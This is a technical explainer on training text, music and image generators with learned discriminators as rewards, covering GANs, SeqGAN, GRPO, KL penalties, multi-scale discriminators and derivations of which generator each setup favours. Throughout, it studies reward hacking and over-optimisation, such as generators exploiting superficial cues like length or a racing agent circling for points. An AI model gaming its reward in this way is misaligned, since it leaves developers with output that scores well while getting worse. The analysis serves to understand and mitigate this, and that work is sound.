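# Learned discriminators as the reward for fine-tuning generative models: over-optimisation and reward hacking

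## What does it mean to use discriminators as a reward?

A discriminator is a model that estimates whether a sample is real or generated. It can be used as a reward for training a generator, a model that produces samples such as text, images, video or the chords that go under a melody. The generator produces samples, the discriminator scores each one, and training adjusts the generator to make high-scoring samples more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical feedback on its own attempts. Developers use it when they want a quality that nobody can write down as a formula but that they have plenty of real examples of, such as chord progressions that sound like a real song or bug fixes that look like a programmer's. They sometimes combine several discriminators, some scoring the whole sample and others only a short stretch or a small patch.

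The discriminator's score is only a proxy for sample quality. A generator trained against it for long enough can raise the score while its samples get worse, and much of the research is about how to delay or prevent this.

### How generators and discriminators learn

Generators of text and music usually build a sample one token at a time, a token being a word, a part of a word or a chord. At every step the generator assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, and then draws one. Pretraining by likelihood adjusts the generator's parameters $\theta$ so that the sequences in a real dataset become as probable as possible:

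$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the generator gives to the token that actually came next. In pretraining the generator continues only real sequences, but in use it has to continue its own. A few odd tokens at the start can lead it into situations that the data never contained, a problem known as exposure bias. *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a system that plays chords to a live melody without knowing the next note. Although the generator was pretrained on 38,000 popular songs, once its first chords clashed with the melody, it continued its own progression and ignored the tune. Reinforcement learning trains the generator on its own output, including its mistakes, so it practises recovering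 from them.

A discriminator learns by binary classification, much as a spam filter does. Each training batch mixes real samples, labelled 1, with fakes, labelled 0. For a sample $y$ the discriminator outputs a number $D(y)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{real}}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{fake}}[\log(1 - D(y))]$$

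The first term gives a discriminator a penalty of about 0.1 if it scores a real sample 0.9, and 4.6 if it scores it 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalised most. The fakes can come from the generator, in which case an ideal discriminator's output depends only on the density ratio (the probability of a sample under the real data divided by its probability under the generator). They can also be made by mismatching parts of real samples. For ReaLchords, Wu and colleagues paired melodies with chords from other songs, so that the discriminator learned whether chords fit a melody. Neither method requires labelling by hand.

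### Why the score has to become a reward

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) did not need reinforcement learning to train a generator against a discriminator. Their generator turned random noise into an image through a chain of smooth operations, so they could compute how a small change in each pixel would alter the discriminator's score and carry that gradient back through the generator to its parameters.

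When the generator produces text, the discriminator's gradient can't pass back to it through the output. The generator picks each word from a list, and no word on the list lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that guidance to change the output slightly makes little sense if no token corresponds to the slight change. This applies to discrete tokens in general, including chords.

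Policy-gradient methods avoid it, because they need no information about how to alter a sample, only a number that rates it. The generator, which reinforcement learning calls a policy, draws samples. The discriminator supplies a reward $R(y)$ for each, and the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]$$

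The right-hand side differentiates only $\log \pi_\theta$, which is smooth, and multiplies the result by the reward. The gradient estimate is noisy because a single reward for a whole paragraph doesn't show which words were responsible for it.

Three algorithms come up again and again, and they differ mainly in how they deal with that noise. REINFORCE applies the formula almost as it stands, usually after subtracting a baseline, the reward one would have expected anyway; in ReaLchords a second network, the value model, estimates this baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also uses a value model, and it limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, so that one batch of samples cannot move the policy far. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual choice in recent work, drops the value model. It draws a group of samples for the same prompt, eight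 of them in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), and rates each sample against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of sample $i$ and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Take four samples with discriminator scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the spread about 0.28, so the best sample gets an advantage $A_i$ of roughly +1.4, the worst gets −1.4, and the two in the middle get nothing. Training then makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely. If all four scores are equal, the group contributes no signal. But scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce nearly the same advantages as the first set, so GRPO can turn a hair-thin and possibly meaningless difference between scores into a full-sized push.

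The same method can train image generators, even though pixels are continuous. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen et al., 2025) applies GRPO to an image generator by treating each step of noise removal as an action.

### The usual objective

Developers rarely maximise the reward alone. The standard objective, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write down for language models, is

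$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the generator's samples. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the generator's output distribution has moved from that of a fixed anchor model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before fine-tuning. It equals the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the generator's own samples. If fine-tuning has made a sentence a hundred times as likely as it was under the anchor, the log-ratio for that sentence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, this gives a penalty of about 0.18 each time the sentence is sampled, which is noticeable but not large compared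 with a discriminator reward that runs from 0 to 1.

A large $\beta$ keeps the generator close to its starting point and limits what it can learn, while a small one lets the reward dominate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens the penalty to PPO's limit on each update. However, PPO's limit resets with every update, whereas the penalty restrains total drift because its anchor is fixed.

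The penalty contains no information about real data beyond what the anchor learned. If a real improvement and a reward hack are equally unlikely under the anchor, they receive the same penalty. The penalty therefore needs a good anchor to be useful. For ReaLchords, Wu and colleagues decided that the starting model was too brittle to be the anchor, so they used a model that sees the whole melody in advance.

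### Over-optimisation, reward hacking and mode collapse

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers who train models against learned scores use three terms for this effect.

Over-optimisation is continuing to train a model when a higher reward no longer means better output. Similarly, a pupil who repeatedly works through the same old exam papers learns the subject at first, but later their marks may rise only because they have memorised the answers.

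Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the reward while the intended quality stays flat or falls. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent in a racing game spun in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter, formal definition that requires the true objective to get worse, so a generator that learned a trick that raised its reward without lowering quality would not count.

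Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only a narrow part of the variety in the data. For example, a chatbot asked for ten jokes might tell the same joke ten times. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and attributed it to training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. The joke may be good, and a discriminator that scores one joke at a time cannot detect the repetition.

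The terms overlap. For example, they all apply to a generator that has found one high-scoring chord loop and, late in training, plays it under every melody.

### From adversarial networks to post-training

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training a generator against a discriminator, in a setup called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The discriminator learns to tell the generator's samples from real data, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes for real. The two models train in alternation, each against the latest version of the other. In theory, training ends when the samples match the data and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

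In 2016, Yu and colleagues introduced SeqGAN, which applied adversarial training to sequences by using the discriminator's output as a reward. They pretrained the generator, a small recurrent network, by maximum likelihood, then updated it with REINFORCE. The reward was the discriminator's probability that a finished sequence was real. To score an unfinished sequence, they had the generator complete it several times and averaged the discriminator's scores. They periodically retrained the discriminator on fresh samples. SeqGAN beat plain likelihood training on poems, speeches and music in their tests, which included judgements by human experts.

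In the same year Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, arrived at much the same construction from the side of control problems. Their learner had recordings of an expert and no reward of any kind. A discriminator learned to separate the expert's actions, each taken together with the situation in which it occurred, from the learner's, and its output told the learner which behaviour to move towards. Across nine simulated tasks the learner almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder ones. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while direct copying of the recordings never got past 60%. (On a task called Reacher, copying needed less data.)

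This line of research then slowed for text. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, place the heyday of adversarial training between 2014 and 2020 and write that it has mostly fallen out of favour since large language models arrived. Early language GANs had been hard to train, and another method for training chatbots soon emerged. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Rewards from automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, came later.

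Adversarial training came back as part of post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers shape a model for use. Several papers appeared in November 2025 alone. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small chatbots to imitate GPT-5-Chat, which exposes only its text, by rewarding answers that a discriminator scored as GPT-5-like. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applied a similar adversarial method to reasoning, with expert answers as the only guide, while Mao and colleagues worked on images and Wu and colleagues on live music. More followed in 2026. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, explain that the approach is appealing because good answers in many fields are easy to recognise, and perhaps to collect, but hard to score, and automatic checkers exist only for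 some tasks. Their discriminators are large language models, which SeqGAN did not have.

### Discriminators and preference models

The reward model in Lambert's second step looks a lot like a discriminator, and it is worth being exact about the difference. A preference reward model learns from human choices. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the model learns a score $r$ such that

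$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model. A discriminator learns from where a sample came from. Nobody has judged whether the real sample is any good, only that it is real. So a preference model can in principle learn to favour answers better than anything in the data, while a discriminator trained on forum posts will count the forum's typos as a sign of authenticity.

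A discriminator and a reward model trained on human preferences can share an architecture and even a loss, but their labels come from different sources. Ye and colleagues train their discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss, labelling the GPT-5 answer as the winner of every pair. Mao and colleagues start from PickScore, a preference model for images, and continue training it as a discriminator with reference images as the real class. The two kinds of model can also agree in practice. The reward models in ReaLchords were trained without human ratings, yet their scores lined up well with people's preferences in a listening test.

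A generator can exploit both preference models and discriminators because each is trained on a finite set of examples and gives reliable scores only for outputs similar to them. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a generator towards outputs that the training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. For a preference model, these correlates are features that annotators tended to approve of, such as an authoritative tone, or the oversaturated colours that Mao and colleagues report for image models. For a discriminator, they are cues that happened to separate real examples from fake ones, such as length, formatting and word choice, which Bou and colleagues identify. A generator can therefore raise its score by matching the length of real text, without improving the content.

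### Frozen, co-trained, or beside a task reward

How easily a generator can do this depends on the part the discriminator plays during fine-tuning.

A frozen discriminator is trained before fine-tuning starts, and its weights then stay fixed, as in ReaLchords. The reward is stable and needs no further training, but any errors in it persist and the generator can exploit them, because the discriminator is never trained on the odd samples that the generator begins to produce.

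A co-trained discriminator keeps learning from fresh samples of the current generator, as in SeqGAN and the work of Ye and colleagues. Once the generator relies on a trick, the trick appears in the generated samples, and the discriminator can learn to score it lower. The drawback is that the reward keeps changing. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that a discriminator trained only on the latest samples can forget earlier failures that the generator could still produce.

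Finally, developers can use a discriminator alongside a task reward, meaning a reward for something other than realism, such as passing a test or choosing chords that suit the melody. Wu and colleagues add the realism reward to the task reward in their live-music system. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two, so a bug fix that looks human but fails its tests earns nothing. Under a sum, it would still earn the realism reward. In both systems the discriminator also keeps training alongside the generator, but its purpose here is to keep the generator from gaining reward overall by exploiting the task reward. The task reward may also be learned, as in the live-music system, where it comes largely from frozen models like those in ReaLchords.

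## How is one reward built from discriminators at several scales?

A developer building such a reward has to decide what each discriminator receives as input, which examples it should learn to reject, how to turn its output into a number, and how to combine the numbers. ReaLchords (2024), an accompaniment system, and Adv-GRPO (Mao et al., 2025), an image method, take almost opposite approaches.

### Whole pieces and fragments

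A song in ReaLchords has at most 256 frames, each a sixteenth note long, which makes 64 beats. Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of model to score how well chords fit a melody over that length. The contrastive model has two encoders, networks that compress the whole melody and the whole chord track into one vector each. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when they point in similar directions. The discriminative model takes both tracks at once and outputs the probability that they belong together. Only the discriminative model is strictly a discriminator, but both learn from the same real and mismatched pairs, and both serve as rewards.

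The contrastive model compares the tracks only after compressing them, so it loses much of the timing and responds mainly to overall harmony. The discriminative model can compare each chord with the note above it. Wu and colleagues checked this by replacing a growing share of the chords in real songs with random ones, without moving the chord changes. Both models' scores fell, and the contrastive model was more sensitive.

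Scores for the whole song penalised brief mistakes too heavily when the generator quickly corrected them. Wu and colleagues therefore made a multi-scale version by training more copies of both models on fragments of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of the full length, which is 128, 64, 32 and 16 frames. During fine-tuning, each copy scores windows that overlap by 50%, so a full-length song has 3, 7, 15 and 31 windows at the four sizes. A wrong chord that lasts one beat falls in two or three of the 31 smallest windows and doesn't affect the scores of the others. This suits live accompaniment, where the generator has to guess the first chords and should be rewarded for recovering from wrong guesses.

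In Adv-GRPO the pieces are parts of an image. One version uses DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels, which outputs one feature vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. Mao and colleagues expect the global feature to reflect the image's content and structure, and the patch features to reflect texture and fine detail. A 16-frame window in ReaLchords contains nothing from the rest of the song, but a patch feature is less local because DINOv2's layers mix information between patches.

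Local scores can also make a reward harder to cheat. *FinPercep-RM* (2025), a reward model for sharpening low-resolution photographs, ties its overall quality score to a map of local defects, on the grounds that a coarse global score is easy to exploit. Two other image methods, *AdvDMD* (2026) and *DualHeads* (2026), add noise to an image before a small network scores it. Heavy noise removes texture but leaves the layout, so changing the amount of noise works partly like changing the window size.

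Using separate discriminators for different scales predates all of these systems. In *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a generator to write the next five sentences of a hotel or restaurant review, given five sentences. Their cohesion discriminator took as input two neighbouring sentences, word by word, while their coherence discriminator took both five-sentence chunks, with each sentence represented by the average of its word vectors.

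One of their examples shows why both are useful, since only the paragraph-level coherence score separated the true continuation from a wrong one. The opening is a complaint about an overpriced hotel with a dirty shared shower. The true continuation, about uncomfortable beds and incompetent staff, got a coherence score of +0.37, and the wrong one, praising the breakfast and the clean rooms, got −0.20. The cohesion scores of neighbouring sentences were nearly the same for both, ranging from −0.01 to 0.08 in the true continuation and from −0.02 to 0.08 in the wrong one.

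### What a discriminator learns to reject

For ReaLchords, Wu and colleagues used only randomly mismatched real tracks as fakes, never the generator's own output. A given chord track is therefore as likely to turn up among the fakes as among the real pairs, and the chords by themselves carry no information about the label. An ideal discriminator trained this way outputs

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x,y) + p(x)\,p(y)}$$

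where $p(x,y)$ is the probability of finding melody $x$ and chords $y$ together in the data, and $p(x)\,p(y)$ is the probability of getting the same combination by random pairing. This measures fit and nothing else. If no song contains a chord track anything like $y$, both probabilities are zero and the formula gives no answer, but the network will still output a score. Nothing in its training has taught it that a chord track can be strange in itself.

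Mismatching can produce harder fakes than these. Cho and colleagues paired each review's opening with its own continuation in shuffled order, and with the continuations of other reviews, both shuffled and unshuffled. In a batch of $B$ reviews, this gives $2B-1$ fakes for every real pair. An opening's own shuffled continuation contains the right sentences, so the discriminator can reject it only by learning about order.

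Mao and colleagues instead use the generator's current images as the fakes, so the discriminator can learn to detect any flaw the generator has, including unanticipated ones. But *CoRe* (2026), which deals with video, points out that a discriminator can also succeed by detecting artefacts that no viewer would notice, and that its reward then pushes the generator towards "arbitrary real-looking outputs rather than good ones". *CoRe* therefore adds a third group to the training data, real videos with poor motion. The loss trains the discriminator to score good real videos above generated ones and, with half the weight, above the poor real ones. The second comparison still provides a training signal once the generated videos have become hard to tell from real ones.

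One system can make use of both kinds of fake. For their 2025 live-music system, Wu and colleagues kept mismatched pairs for the models that judge fit, and added a discriminator that learns to tell the generator's chords from those in the dataset. They did not give this discriminator the melody, so that it would learn what chord tracks look like in general and still work when the melody is unfamiliar.

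The "real" examples can themselves be generated images. Mao and colleagues had another image generator, Qwen-Image, make eight reference images for every prompt. The set can also be small. In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator called GAN-RM on 500 of the generator's own images and 500 target images from JourneyDB, a collection of images made with Midjourney. GAN-RM works at a single scale. A small network on top of CLIP, a pretrained vision model, outputs the probability that a whole image belongs to the target set. To extend the training set, Liu and colleagues then had GAN-RM score a new batch of generated images and retrained it with the highest-scoring images as soft positives and low-scoring ones as negatives.

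They used GAN-RM to rank ten samples per prompt, then fine-tuned the generator on pairs of the best and the worst, rather than using reinforcement learning of the kind described so far. With the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, this matched or beat, on most of their measures, a method that relied on a million human preference labels. Fourteen evaluators also preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the original model's 74.4% of the time. With the larger SDXL, the method with human labels scored higher on the measures that imitate human preference. GAN-RM did better on FID, which measures distance from a reference set, but that reference set was JourneyDB, where GAN-RM's targets came from.

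### The cost of short windows

Wu and colleagues tested the ReaLchords models on songs held out from training. They measured how often the contrastive model ranked a melody's true chords first, or in the top ten, among the candidates. They tested the discriminative model on equal numbers of real and mismatched pairs and reported F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that were real) and recall (the share of real pairs that were accepted).

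| Window | Contrastive: true chords ranked first | Contrastive: true chords in top ten | Discriminative: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 frames (64 beats) | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 128 frames (32 beats) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 64 frames (16 beats) | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 32 frames (8 beats) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 16 frames (4 beats) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the contrastive model does worse on short windows because unmatched fragments are more likely to fit each other by chance, which matters most for a model that focuses on harmony. For example, four beats of melody built on C, E and G fit a C major chord from any number of songs, but the test counts only one of those pairings as correct. Such coincidences are rare over 64 beats.

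If that is right, part of the fall is due to a fault in the test, not in the model. But the training data has the same fault. The shorter the window, the more often a good match is labelled as fake, so the scores meant to reward local quality are learned from the noisiest labels.

The discriminative model appears to hold up much better, but the two columns are hard to compare. Ranking the true chords above all other candidates is far harder than accepting or rejecting one pair at a time. F1 is also a lenient measure here, because a model that accepted every pair would score 0.67. The discriminative model would be a fairly weak reward for training a generator, since its published precision and recall imply that it accepts more than a third of the mismatched pairs at every window length.

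Cho and colleagues found a similar gap in text. They mixed the true continuation with 100 wrong ones. On hotel reviews, their best coherence discriminator ranked the true one first 26% of the time, while their best cohesion discriminator, which saw only a pair of sentences, did so 12% of the time. On Yelp reviews, the figures were 39% and 14%. The two discriminators also encode their input differently, so input length may not be the only cause of the gap.

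### Turning an output into a number

ReaLchords uses its discriminative model's probability directly as the reward. This works less well when generated samples are easy to identify. In *Diversity-Promoting GAN*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found that a plain classifier could tell generated reviews from real ones with almost 99% accuracy. Nearly all generated text therefore got a reward close to 0, however much it differed from real text. Rewards at the high end were also close together. In the paper's example, a mildly novel sentence gets 0.997 and an extremely novel one gets 0.998.

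Their solution, DP-GAN, replaced the classifier with a language model $D$ and gave each word the reward

$$R(y_k) = -\log D(y_k \mid y_{<k})$$

They trained $D$ to assign high probability to generated text and low probability to real text. Because of the minus sign in the reward, phrases that the generator overuses become predictable to $D$ and get a low reward, while wording that is common in real text but rare in the generator's gets a higher one. The reward is not capped at 1, so it still distinguishes good sentences from better ones. $D$ also scores every word in a single pass over the text, whereas SeqGAN had to complete an unfinished sentence several times to score it.

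Wu and colleagues use $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward from the chord-only discriminator in their 2025 system, where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a sample is real. A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, 0.9 gives 2.3 and 0.99 gives 4.6, so looking more real always increases the reward. The curve is flat near $D=0$, so a generator whose samples all look fake gets little guidance. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) preferred a bounded reward, $2D-1$ for each word, because they found that it helped keep training stable.

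The DINO version of Adv-GRPO doesn't use a probability at all. Mao and colleagues leave DINOv2 frozen and train only a small head $h$ that turns a feature vector $f$ into a score, using the hinge loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[\max(0,\, 1-h(f))] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\max(0,\, 1+h(f))]$$

The loss pushes the head's scores above +1 for reference images and below −1 for generated ones. Once an example's score passes its threshold, the example adds nothing to the loss, so easy cases are not pushed towards ever more extreme scores. The raw score $h(f)$ is the reward.

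Cho and colleagues trained their discriminators only to rank a true continuation above the wrong ones, so a score of 0.08 means little on its own. They subtract the average score of the wrong continuations from the raw score and use the difference as the reward.

### Combining the numbers

Adv-GRPO applies the same head to the global feature and to a random selection $S$ of $n$ patches. Mao and colleagues weight the global and local parts 7:3, in the reward as well as in the loss:

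$$R(x) = 0.7\, h(f_{\text{global}}) + 0.3 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S} h(f_j)$$

An image with a global score of −0.5 and an average patch score of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.23. Good texture partly makes up for the weak composition. Mao and colleagues also tried the vision model SigLIP, which provided only a global feature. The sample images still improved, so it is unclear how much the patches contribute.

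In ReaLchords, Wu and colleagues add the reward models' scores, multiplied by 50, to separate penalties for holding a chord too long, staying silent and stopping early. The generator receives only the total, at its last token. This total doesn't separate the windows' contributions, so the small windows can't help identify which chords earned the reward, although they were meant to. They do change how much one mistake can lower the total.

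In DP-GAN, Xu and colleagues multiply word-level and sentence-level rewards. A sentence's reward is the average of its words' rewards, and each word's final reward is its own reward times its sentence's. A novel word therefore receives a lower reward in a repetitive sentence than in a novel one.

When scores are simply added, the one that varies most has the largest effect on the ranking. Suppose discriminator A gives four samples 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, while discriminator B gives them 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The sum ranks the samples in A's order, and B hardly matters. Wu and colleagues (2025) normalise each score before averaging. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) normalises each reward within its GRPO group before adding, because an easy formatting reward had overwhelmed the reward for correct answers. In the example,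 normalising each discriminator's scores separately gives the first sample +1.4 from A and −1.4 from B, and the fourth sample the reverse, so the scores cancel. B's differences of 0.01, which may be noise, now count as much as A's differences of 0.4.

There is little evidence that scoring at several scales beats scoring well at one. The best evidence comes from DP-GAN. On Yelp reviews, a generator trained by likelihood produced 6,600 distinct three-word sequences. The sentence-level reward raised this to 15,700, the word-level reward to 29,000, and the two together to 49,600. Longer output accounts for some of the increase, since the generator with only the sentence-level reward produced almost three times as many words as the likelihood-trained one. But the generator with both rewards produced about 50% more words than the one with only the word-level reward, and 71% more distinct sequences.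 Annotators ranked the combination first overall on all three datasets, though never first for fluency.

Cho and colleagues report less encouraging results. Their judges preferred the generator trained with both discriminators to the one trained by likelihood, by 37% to 32% for coherence and 36% to 31% for cohesion, with the rest neutral. But on hotel reviews, overlap with the true continuation (BLEU-4) rose from 0.19 to 0.27 with the cohesion reward alone, 0.25 with the coherence reward alone, and only 0.24 with both.

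de Masson d'Autume and colleagues called it a promising approach to use several discriminators, each biased towards one aspect of the text, such as grammar or local or global structure. An appendix to the same paper lists ensembles among the things that had not helped. They had combined discriminators of different architectures, hoping that the simple ones would pick up simple failures such as repeated words, and did no better than with a single one. They don't report a test of discriminators divided by scale.

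In ReaLchords, the multi-scale version produced better harmony than the full-length one, but it also used many more reward models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of having more models. For the 2025 system, Wu and colleagues dropped the windows and scored fit with eight full-length models. They used a contrastive and a discriminative model, each in a version with pitch and a version with only rhythm, and trained each version twice from different random starting points.

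## What does a generator learn if it maximises a discriminator's score?

The generator usually receives a discriminator's reward as one number per sample, whatever windows and weights were used to compute it. If the discriminator is ideal, we can derive in a few lines of algebra which generator maximises that reward, and this generator often doesn't match the data.

Suppose songs can end in three ways, A, B and C, with probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ in the data. The starting model generates them with probabilities $q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, so it overuses A and underuses C. Fine-tuning should turn $q$ into $p$.

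### The ideal discriminator

If each training batch holds as many real samples as generated ones, a sample $y$ contributes $p(y)\log D(y) + q(y)\log(1-D(y))$ to the discriminator's objective. The derivative with respect to $D(y)$ is $p/D - q/(1-D)$, which equals zero when

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved the formula for $D^*$ in 2014. The discriminator's logit is $\log(D/(1-D))$, which for an ideal discriminator equals the log of the density ratio. For the three endings, $D^*$ is 0.45, 0.50 and 0.67, and the logits are −0.18, 0 and 0.69.

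The discriminator's logit is a natural reward because it is positive for whatever the generator produces too rarely and negative for whatever it produces too often. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses it to fine-tune image generators, and *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it to train a text generator with REINFORCE.

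### A frozen discriminator

Write $\pi$ for the generator during fine-tuning, and let the starting model be the anchor of the KL penalty. The usual objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all samples $y$, and let $\pi^*(y) = q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann distribution and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

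Putting in the logit reward $r = \log(p/q)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)^{1/\beta}\, q(y)^{1-1/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum. At $\beta = 1$ the starting model drops out and the generator matches the data exactly. With a larger $\beta$ it stops partway. With a smaller one, the exponent on $q$ is negative and the generator overshoots. At $\beta = 0.25$ the three endings have weights $p^4/q^3$ of 0.29, 0.30 and 1.60, which give probabilities of about (0.13, 0.14, 0.73).

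So C, the rarest ending in the data, comes to dominate the generator's songs, even though the discriminator's scores are correct. This happens because C has the highest density ratio. Its reward stays at $\log 2$ however often the generator uses it, since a frozen discriminator still compares the data with the starting model. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, all but about one song in eleven million would end in C.

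Beltran-Velez and colleagues' experiments only partly fit this. They froze their discriminator and tried values of $\beta$ from 1 down to 0.025 (they write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$). Without classifier-free guidance, the usual sampling aid, $\beta = 1$ brought the images closer to the data in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and distance measure. But $\beta$ worked best at around 0.1 to 0.2, where the formula predicts a severe overshoot. The images became less varied at 0.05, and the generator had collapsed by 0.025.

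One likely reason is that their learned logits understated the true ratios. At small $\beta$ they added a penalty that stops the discriminator's score from changing sharply, and this penalty probably shrinks the scores. In their ablation, the generator collapsed without the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, while adding it at $\beta = 1$ worsened the results. Training also lasted only 3,000 steps and may have stopped before reaching the optimum. So in practice, the safe value of $\beta$ has to be found by trial.

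Other conversions of the score have other optima. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the ideal discriminator gives $e^r = (p+q)/q$, so at $\beta = 1$

$$\pi^*(y) \propto q(y)\cdot\frac{p(y)+q(y)}{q(y)} = p(y)+q(y)$$

This is an equal mixture of the data and the starting model, so half of the original error remains. In the example, the mixture is (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 gives (0.34, 0.24, 0.41), which also overshoots, but less than the logit does.

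What the generator learns also depends on which fakes the discriminator was trained on. For ReaLchords, Wu and colleagues used mismatched pairs as fakes, for which the ideal logit is $\log\big(p(y\mid x)/p(y)\big)$, with $x$ the melody and $y$ the chords. If the anchor already matched the data distribution $p(y\mid x)$, fine-tuning with this logit as the reward at $\beta = 1$ would move it to a distribution proportional to $p(y\mid x)^2/p(y)$, away from the data and towards chords that suit this melody and few others. ReaLchords uses the probability as the reward instead of the logit, but this pushes the generator in the same direction.

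### A co-trained discriminator

A discriminator that keeps up with the generator compares the data with $\pi$, not with $q$, so its ideal logit is $\log(p/\pi)$. If training settles, $\pi$ must be the optimum for the reward that $\pi$ itself produces:

$$\pi \propto q\left(\frac{p}{\pi}\right)^{1/\beta} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^{1+1/\beta} \propto p^{1/\beta}\,q \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \propto p^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\; q^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

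Both exponents are positive and add up to 1, so the generator ends up between the starting model and the data and can't overshoot.

| $\beta$ | Frozen discriminator | Co-trained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.55, 0.30, 0.14) | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.55, 0.30, 0.14) |
| 0.5 | (0.37, 0.27, 0.36) | (0.54, 0.30, 0.16) |
| 0.25 | (0.13, 0.14, 0.73) | (0.52, 0.30, 0.18) |
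| 0.04 | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) |

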